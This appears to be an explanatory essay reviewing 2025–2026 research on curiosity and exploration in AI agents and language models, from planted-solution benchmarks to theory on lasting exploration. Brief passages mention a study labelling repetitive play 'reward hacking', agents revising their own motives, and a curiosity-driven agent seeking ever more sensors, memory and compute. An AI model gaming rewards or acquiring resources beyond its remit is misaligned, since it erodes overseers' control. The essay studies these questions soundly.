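Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover. This was true on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench two of the three models used the solution in more than 60% of the runs in which they found it.

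Giving gpt-oss-120b a larger reasoning budget raised its use of the planted solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% of runs to 37%, but on AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every budget. Telling it to investigate every file it found also helped, and gave the best results on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions.

A file-editing tool had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 16% of runs when it had only the command line, and in 8% when it also had the editor. With different agent software, the figures were 17% and 11%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that a model with a dedicated tool applies it out of habit before looking around. The editor also raised the success rate on the original tasks, which conflicts with their claim that the settings that produce the most curiosity also produce the best performance. That claim fits their results for prompts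 better than their results for tools.

Narrow training also reduced the use of planted solutions. Over ten attempts, a model fine-tuned only on AppWorld tasks used the planted solution at least once in 27% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 42% for a model fine-tuned on a broader range of terminal tasks. The narrow model succeeded more often on single attempts, 44% to 35%, but the broader one did slightly better over ten, 69% to 67%. Training on a task's own domain did not reduce use of the solution on SWE-Bench, where a model trained on software repairs used it more often than the one trained on terminal tasks.

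### Is ignoring an answer a lack of curiosity?

An agent might ignore a planted solution because it suspects a trap. To check this, Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the agents' reasoning just after each discovery. The model found no cases of suspicion, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 5% of the cases where they ignored the solution. Usually the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it in passing and carried on.

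The agents could also use the answer. When told to find and run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs and solved 82% of the tasks. It solved 56% when the file was there but it was given no such instruction. Prompting it to reflect on its observations as soon as it found the file raised its use of the file from 37% to 53%.

Another possibility is that training has taught models not to take shortcuts, so they ignore an answer key without giving a reason. Their stated reasoning can't rule this out, because a model may not write down everything that influences its choice. But gpt-oss-120b used the file just as rarely when it had the innocuous name "README.md", which counts against this explanation.

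The most plausible explanation, which Engländer and colleagues suggest, is that training rewards sticking to a plan. In expert demonstrations, a command usually returns what the expert was looking for, so the model gets little practice at changing course when it finds something unexpected. The researchers tried three ways of training models out of sticking to a plan, and none worked.

The agents failed at instrumental information-seeking, which is a real weakness but not the absence of a curiosity drive. A perfect planner with no interest in novelty would open the file, because that one easy action might settle the whole task. The agents either didn't notice that the file was relevant or underestimated its value. A reward for novelty might have made them open it, but so might a better estimate of its value.

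The models tested were all open-weight and from 2025, so the findings may not apply to models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Even the leading models of early 2026 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Success in its games doesn't show that a model has overcome the problem, because a player has every reason to examine whatever appears on the screen. An agent sending a message has less reason to look, since it already has a plan that seems to work.

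### Choosing what to learn

A better test for a curiosity drive lets agents choose their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Each of the six potions required two or four ingredients in the right order, and some recipes contained clues to others. On each of 144 turns, the player chose which potion to make and tried a recipe. A surprise test then covered all six potions and two new ones. The people were not paid for learning recipes.

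People brewed the right potion on 40% of their turns and got 64% of the original six right in the test. They tended to learn the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in rotation. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed the right potion more often during free play but did much worse in the test, because they often repeated a recipe they had already solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed poorly throughout, though it did much better when acrobatic moves replaced the potions.

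Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploits a known way to get positive feedback. But we should expect an agent whose only goal is to succeed on each turn to repeat what worked. The people's behavior is more surprising, because they kept learning when they had nothing obvious to gain. They may have been driven by curiosity, or they may have assumed that learning was the point of the exercise.

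Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the people. It scored almost perfectly on the six original potions and rotated among them. Prompting GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B to reason step by step reduced the gap between their play and their test results, so prompting can change their narrow behaviour. Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the main experiment, and all five models are now old.

People also differed widely from one another, while repeated runs of one model were much alike. This difference may matter more in practice, because systems such as OMNI use a language model to pick out interesting tasks. If many of them rely on the same model, they may all leave the same questions unexplored.

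### Exploration without rewards?

In the 1920s, experimenters let rats wander through a maze with no food in it. When the experimenters later added food, the rats' performance improved abruptly, which suggested that they had already learned the layout without a reward. The psychologist Edward Tolman called this latent learning. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models.

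Xiong and colleagues train a model in two phases. In the first, the model trains on its own unchecked answers to questions. They give every answer a score of 1 instead of GRPO's usual score, which makes all the model's answers more likely, right or wrong, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original policy. In the second phase, training continues with normal rewards.

| Model | Before training | First phase only | Rewards throughout | Both phases |
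|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 49.0% | 52.0% | 54.8% | 55.6% |

Across the six models tested, the first phase raised the final average score on six mathematics tests by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Each score is the best average reached during training, so some of these small differences may be luck.

The comparison with rats is weak, because a rat in a maze sees corridors it has never seen, whereas the model learns only from its own answers. On a test of school arithmetic problems, the Llama model's score rose from 23% to 64% with no new information. It could probably solve many of these problems already, and training made it do so more reliably or present its answers in the expected form. The accompanying proof also assumes that the model already tends to favour better answers. The experiment therefore shows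 that a model can improve by reinforcing its existing tendencies, which is useful but involves little exploration.

### Five conditions for a curious agent

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the reward for learning progress in 1991, is one of the authors of a paper that denies that current language agents are curious at all. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that such agents explore only "stochastically". Their weights are fixed after training, so drawing more varied answers or searching through more of them changes how someone samples the model without improving what it predicts about the world. They propose five conditions for calling an agent curious:

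1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the model's context, the text it can currently read.
5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious within a domain someone else chose. The fifth applies only to open-ended work. Suppose two agents are studying a new material. One produces many different hypotheses but tests them in no particular order, so it isn't curious under this definition. The other is curious because it predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the most informative experiment, and keeps what it learns.

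Many methods that researchers describe as curious fail the test. For example, Dai and colleagues' training bonus measures how unusual the model's own answer is, which doesn't involve predicting anything about an environment. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, stores skills that worked but does not choose actions to improve its predictions. But Amayuelas and colleagues find some systems that meet the first four conditions. One is WorldLLM, which keeps hypotheses about its environment in plain language, revises them as results come in, and uses their errors to decide what to try next.

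An obvious reply is that language models learn from their context. A model that has watched a lever open a door three times will predict the fourth time better, even though its weights haven't changed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy the first two conditions. But they object that nothing in it makes the agent seek out informative observations, and that the learning disappears when the text does. (They cite Elmoznino and colleagues' work on rewarding in-context learning as a step towards the third condition.)

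Another reply is that agents with tools already run experiments, since they issue commands and read the results. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that interaction is necessary but not sufficient. They cite Engländer and colleagues' agents, which saw the solution but continued without using it.

This answer is less convincing for the best current agents. In one ARC-AGI-3 setup that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote a separate set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. It also kept lasting notes. This seems to meet the first two conditions and probably the fourth. Fixed weights are no obstacle in principle either, since RL² learned new mazes through its memory.

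The third condition is harder to meet and the most open to dispute. The proposed test offers an agent two actions of similar value for its task. A curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and should lose that preference when the experimenter removes its intrinsic reward. A perfect planner would fail this test because it values information only for the task and has no intrinsic reward to remove. So the conditions reasonably define a curiosity drive, but an agent could explore very well without meeting them.

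### Answering questions and posing them

The fifth condition is based on dividing science into two jobs, answering given questions and coming up with good ones. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that research on language agents has concentrated on the first. AI systems for research, such as AlphaEvolve, which improves programs to raise a score, can choose their own sub-goals, but people set the overall problem and decide what counts as success.

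The year's mathematical results fit this description. Besides the cycle double cover conjecture, AI helped settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved working with Claude. OpenAI also produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team sees such results as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally.

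These achievements are strong evidence against the idea that an agent must choose its own questions before it can do original work. They also make the division look less sharp, because a long proof involves many smaller questions that nobody has asked before, such as whether a simpler version of the claim is true. An agent can ask these purely because the answers might help it prove the theorem.

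Choosing the theorem is different, because no larger problem gives the choice its value. A person can supply a broader aim, such as advancing number theory, but then needs a way to tell which questions advance it. An intrinsic reward is one candidate. AutoDiscovery, which Amayuelas and colleagues consider the closest to meeting the fifth condition, has a language model state how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after a test on real data. It then favours the lines of inquiry that change the model's beliefs the most. People supply the data but not a research question.

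This is a better argument for an intrinsic reward than the games or the planted solutions provide, because an agent without a question needs some basis for choosing one. But a change in belief is a poor measure of importance, since a surprising fact can also be trivial. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas, but a test of whether agents can invent solutions may not test whether they can choose problems. That choice is hard to score, because its importance can take much longer to become clear than a training run lasts. Mathematicians learned how much depended on Riemann's question only through decades of later work.

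## Must an agent stay curious once it is competent?

An agent in a small world that never changes can finish learning about it. Suppose one action earns 0.02 less per step than the best one, and the agent gets a count bonus of 0.1/√N for trying an action the Nth time. Once the agent has tried the best action many times, that action's bonus is close to zero. The worse action then looks better only while its bonus is above 0.02, which lasts about 25 tries. A reward for information also runs out, since the total can't exceed the agent's initial uncertainty. Once the agent has nothing left to learn, more exploration only lowers its score.

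Few places outside a laboratory are like this. Shops change their prices, and a city holds more facts than any robot could store.

### When knowledge goes out of date

In the earlier slot-machine example, arm A pays 0.6 and arm B pays either 1 or 0. Now suppose that before each pull there is a fixed chance that a coin toss resets B's payment to 1 or 0. The best plan is to stay with B while it pays 1, go back to A when B pays 0, and test B again after a wait. An agent that never tests B averages 0.6.

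| Chance of a new toss before each pull | When to test B again after it pays 0 | Average reward per pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | On the 78th pull | 0.79 |
| 1% | On the 25th pull | 0.78 |
| 10% | On the 8th pull | 0.72 |
| 50% | On the 4th pull | 0.63 |
| More than 67% | Never | 0.60 |

If the agent were told B's payment before every pull, it would average 0.8 per pull, so occasional tests capture most of the benefit of knowing B's payment when B changes slowly. The agent keeps testing for as long as it runs, and it doesn't need a curiosity drive to do so, because the expected gain in external reward from each test outweighs the expected loss.

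When an option changes very often, the result of testing it is usually out of date before the agent can use it. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) illustrates this with a game that pays a dollar for each head. One coin lands heads 99% of the time. The other comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. A single toss reveals which kind it is, but there is a 99% chance that a new coin from the bag replaces it before the next toss. After a head, the chance that the next toss of the second coin lands heads is only 50.5%, so the player should toss the first coin every time and earn an average of 99 cents a toss.

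Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn guess about the world, picks the second coin at least 49.5% of the time and earns at most 75 cents. Variants designed for changing worlds discount or discard old data, which improves their estimates of the current rewards. They still toss the second coin because they don't account for how much an observation affects beliefs about future rewards, which Liu and colleagues call information durability.

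Their own method, predictive sampling, draws a plausible sequence of future rewards and calculates what it implies about each action's current reward. If the sampled future rewards reveal little about current ones, the agent has little to gain from exploring. For the second coin, even the most favourable future raises the estimated chance of a head to only 51%, so the agent always tosses the first. Predictive sampling beat Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated.

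An agent rewarded for information gain would do badly in this game. Every new coin brings new uncertainty, so the total information available is no longer limited, and tossing the second coin yields almost 1 bit each time, forever. Unlike television static, this information is about a hidden fact about the world, but that fact has usually changed before the next toss. The information could affect the player's choice only if new coins arrived on fewer than 2% of tosses, because only then would one head make another more than 99% likely.

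### Worlds too big to learn

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning problems as those in which the best agents never stop learning. It contrasts them with problems like the board game Go, where an agent can stop learning once it has mastered the game.

The formal definition treats an agent as switching among a set of policies, called a basis, in response to its experience. If an agent could at some point settle on one policy for good, its learning could end. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents can ever settle in this way.

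Whether an agent settles depends on the basis. If the basis contains only "always pull A" and "always pull B", an agent that keeps retesting B never settles. But if the basis also includes "test B on the 25th pull after each failure", the agent can follow that one policy forever. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that there are infinitely many ways to describe the same agent. An agent can therefore "never stop learning" in this sense by continuing to respond to events, without any curiosity drive.

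Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton give a stronger reason for an agent to keep learning. Their big world hypothesis, as the Canadian research institute Amii (2023) summarises it, is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls this obvious because the world contains many other agents. An agent has to rely on approximations and should adjust them to the part of the world it is in.

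For example, suppose a robot works in a building with 1,000 doors, each with a fixed code that has ten possible values. The robot can remember 100 codes, and it spends each month in a different wing of 100 doors. Learning one wing's codes gives it about 332 bits of information. By the time it returns to the first wing, it has overwritten those codes and must learn them again, even though they haven't changed. A reward for information gain never runs out here, because forgetting restores the robot's uncertainty. The robot could even earn more reward by forgetting a code than by remembering it.

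A small agent cannot store everything, so it must keep deciding what to retain and what to forget. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* draws this conclusion, and Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, use the same limit to motivate continual learning.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). This is the idea that large models converge on the underlying structure of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in enough simulated worlds should be able to act in the real one without further training. Both views may be partly right, because the laws of motion are simple but an agent can't work out the door codes from them. Sutton gives the example of what his interviewers are thinking, which matters to him but which he says no simulation can supply.

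He also objects that large language models do not learn while they run, since their weights don't change. Learning from context, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games, partly answers this objection. But a context is finite, and if the big world hypothesis is right, any context will eventually be too small.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, try to turn the hypothesis into a theorem. They treat the agent as part of the world it acts in, so that however much its capacity grows, the world is always larger. They then give it a goal called interactivity:

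interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, and behaviour includes both what the agent observes and what it does. An agent that repeats one action in an unchanging scene scores close to zero because its future behaviour is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past behaviour doesn't help to predict its future behaviour. K can't be computed in general, so in practice the reward is the error of a predictor that stops learning now minus the error of one that continues to learn.

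Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this practical goal is suboptimal if it stops learning. The result follows from the goal itself, which rewards the agent for continuing to learn. When learning stops, the two errors become equal and the reward is zero. The theorem does not cover agents with ordinary goals. Lewandowski and colleagues also suggest using interactivity as an intrinsic reward to direct exploration. In their experiment, an agent that observed only its own actions could sustain interactivity with a deep linear network, but its performance collapsed with a standard nonlinear one. A lasting reward for learning therefore doesn't ensure that an agent remains able to learn.

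### The price of trying everything

A designer might want a guarantee that an agent will eventually act as well as possible, whatever world it is in. Theorists call this asymptotic optimality. Let V*(h) be the best expected future reward available after the history h, and V(h) the expected future reward under the agent's own policy, with later rewards discounted and the scale running from 0 to 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

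V*(h) − V(h) → 0

in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Under the weak version, only the average of this gap over time has to approach zero. Both versions judge the agent from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap meets the standard if it does as well as possible inside the trap.

Even the modest guarantee of asymptotic optimality is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, given unlimited time, will with probability 1 make any given event either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a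 great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They compare this to a mental hospital, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction.

The proof relies on the guarantee that the agent will do well in every computable world. Suppose the agent has pressed a red button 50 times, with poor results, and never presses it again. Some computable world matches its experience so far exactly, but in that world a 51st press would bring maximum reward forever. There, the agent does worse than the best policy forever, which breaks the guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of presses, and to any plan that a computer can follow. An agent with the guarantee must therefore keep repeating every such plan forever, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

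Some of those plans may be fatal. If each attempt at such a plan carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000, and the chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

The theorem makes one assumption about the real world, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven: the agent never reaches a situation where it can expect almost maximal reward from then on. An agent in that situation could safely stop exploring. For the first outcome to follow, destruction must also remain possible, meaning that some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would destroy the agent with at least some minimum probability. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because opportunities for destruction may persist but become rare.

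The result concerns unlimited time and puts no limit on how long the disaster may take, so a robot with a working life of ten years could formally satisfy the guarantee and never fall into a trap. The result also covers only agents that satisfy the guarantee, not all curious agents. An agent can explore forever and probably survive if its risks shrink fast enough. If the first experiment carries a 1% risk of destruction and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk is at most 2%.

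A cautious agent has to give up the guarantee and accept that it may miss something good. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the second action will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying that action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But after a failed try at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so a perfect planner stops. If the rewards begin at step 1,000, this agent never finds out. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable. They recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tested it.

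They also propose an agent called Mentee. Like the agent in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, it leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help less and less as it learns. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. The mentor doesn't need to be an expert, but it must be trustworthy enough not to cause a disaster. In a simple world with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

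### Would an agent remove its own curiosity?

So far the designer has decided whether an agent keeps exploring. A sufficiently advanced agent might be able to change its own motives, and there is an argument that it would then discard a curiosity drive. It has five premises:

1. The agent has a goal other than learning, such as running a factory efficiently.
2. It can predict how a change in its motives would affect that goal, and can make the change.
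3. It judges the change by that goal alone.
4. It can estimate how much a given piece of information would help.
5. A curiosity drive sometimes makes it pay more for information than the information is worth to the goal.

If all five hold, the agent does better by removing the drive and seeking information only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

A 1974 experiment with pigeons, described in *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025), gives some support to the fifth premise. The pigeons chose between an option that always gave food and one that gave it half the time. After a bird chose the second option, a coloured light showed whether food was coming. The pigeons preferred this option, although it halved their food and they could not act on the information. When the lights no longer predicted the food, they strongly preferred the certain option.

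Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, reached a similar conclusion in *In Praise of Boredom* (January 2009). He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it devotes a lot of resources to finding better methods, and fewer as improvements become harder to find. It then uses the best method it knows over and over, without anything like boredom. If it can find better methods by reasoning, it may not even need to explore by trial.

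Yudkowsky thinks people are different. Exploring helped our ancestors, so we evolved boredom and now want new experiences for their own sake. This limits the argument, because the third premise is false for any agent that values discovery in itself. Such an agent would want to keep its curiosity, just as most people would refuse a pill that made them content to watch one film forever.

The third premise may also fail for an agent with an ordinary exploration bonus. If the agent maximises r_external + β × r_intrinsic, both terms belong to its objective, so removing the second would not be an improvement by the agent's own standard. It might instead prefer to make its curiosity easier to satisfy. The argument therefore works best for an agent that already treats curiosity as a tool for something else.

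Competition could have the same effect without any agent revising itself, because small disadvantages in growth compound. Suppose one group of agents reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10% a year, while another spends 1% of its earnings on useless curiosity and grows by 9.9%. After 1,000 years the first group is about 2.5 times as large as the second, and after 10,000 years about 9,000 times, though no real group could keep growing at that rate for so long.

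Bostrom's *The future of human evolution* (2004) warns that unrestrained evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating every form of being that we care about. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes how a mind with nearly all human values except boredom might spend the rest of time replaying a single, highly optimised experience. Such a mind would work perfectly well, so its performance would not reveal that anything was missing.

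### Reasons to keep a general drive

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because calculating what information is worth takes a lot of computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out that an agent smaller than its world can't hold an exact model of it or think through every possible course of action. Suppose working out the value of a discovery lowers an agent's reward by 0.3, while a simple rule, such as investigating anything unfamiliar that looks safe, lowers it by 0.1 on average through mistakes. The agent should then use the rule. Such a rule considerably helped the limited worm-hunting agents of the optimal-reward framework.

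But an agent can follow a rule of investigating unfamiliar things without valuing novelty itself. It can still ignore unfamiliar things that are plainly useless, and it can drop the rule when it gets a faster computer. Limited computing power is therefore a good reason to keep a rough habit of exploring, but a weaker reason to keep a curiosity drive.

Another objection is that nobody can foresee the uses of knowledge. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before cryptographers needed them. An agent can allow for this without knowing which discoveries will matter. If one in 200 discoveries with no immediate use has turned out to be worth 500, and the rest nothing, each new one is worth 2.5 on average, and the agent can spend up to that amount on each. This works only if past discoveries are a fair guide to future ones. The most important uses may depend on abilities the agent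 does not yet have, and then it has no record to estimate from.

A drive could also outperform calculation by being cheap and general. Gershman proposes one for agents that choose their own goals. The attraction of a goal is

U = V − V̂

where V is the reward the agent can expect from pursuing the goal and V̂ is its current estimate of that reward. If V is 0.8 and V̂ is 0.3, the goal has an attraction of 0.5. As the agent learns what the goal is worth, V̂ rises to 0.8, the attraction falls to zero, and the agent moves on.

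This drive needs little extra computation, because U equals the sum of the discounted prediction errors that many learning agents already calculate. It also discourages an agent that can choose its own rewards from deceiving itself by rating everything highly, because once it expects everything to be that good, nothing can exceed its expectations. Gershman also describes a version that combines this drive with ordinary value, so that an agent with nothing left to learn goes back to pursuing reward. His case for the drive rests on theory and on findings from psychology, such as how quickly people get used to good fortune. It is still an open question whether the drive would work better than calculated information-seeking in a capable agent.

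### The Artificial Agency Program

Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, makes a more ambitious case for lasting curiosity. In this research agenda, learning progress is the core objective of both people and machines. At each step the agent earns a reward for learning progress and pays for the resources it used:

net reward = learning progress − costs of observing, acting, computing and remembering

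If something would take too much effort to understand, the agent is discouraged from studying it. What the agent can learn also depends on what it can sense, model and influence. Csaky argues that when one of these limits its progress, the agent should try to improve it, for instance by getting a better sensor or more memory. With a new ability, the agent can ask questions it couldn't have asked before. He notes that a person a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology. On this view, an agent stays curious as it becomes more competent because competence gives it new things to learn.

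The self-revision argument doesn't apply to such an agent either, because if learning progress is its only final goal, it has no other goal by which to judge its curiosity wasteful. But having only that goal makes it harder to ensure that the agent is useful to anyone else, since a fact can be easy to learn but unimportant. In response, Csaky hypothesizes that, in many settings, whatever increases learning progress also tends to increase useful control over the environment. He describes results that would count against this hypothesis, such as better prediction without better control on important tasks.

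Another of Csaky's hypotheses weakens the case for a separate learning reward. He suggests that agents will be pushed towards better prediction without one if they can't stop interacting with the world and are penalised for action, memory use and frequent changes of policy. If that is correct, these penalties could produce much of the behaviour that the learning reward is meant to produce. Csaky calls the paper a working draft, and it proposes experiments to test these ideas rather than reporting results. Developers of a real system would also need to monitor the expected pressure to acquire more sensors, memory and computing power, since an agent that always seeks to learn more may always seek more resources.

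### What competition would keep

If a curious agent and a calculating one make the same choices using the same resources, competition can't favour either. It can favour the calculating agent when knowledge has no further use, as with the unopened chest on the diver's last dive. The curious agent can have the advantage when calculating is slow or would lead an agent to miss a discovery that later proves valuable.

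Competition should therefore preserve information-seeking behaviour wherever the world keeps changing or is too large to learn, because agents that stop looking fall behind. Even the paperclip maker would face new problems as it spread to unfamiliar places, so it might keep exploring for much longer than Yudkowsky suggests. Competition does not protect the valuing of knowledge for itself in the same way. That value could survive because it uses few resources, or because rivals are few, but it could also disappear without any drop in the number of experiments or discoveries. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only possible remedy for such losses is a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits help future intelligent beings succeed.
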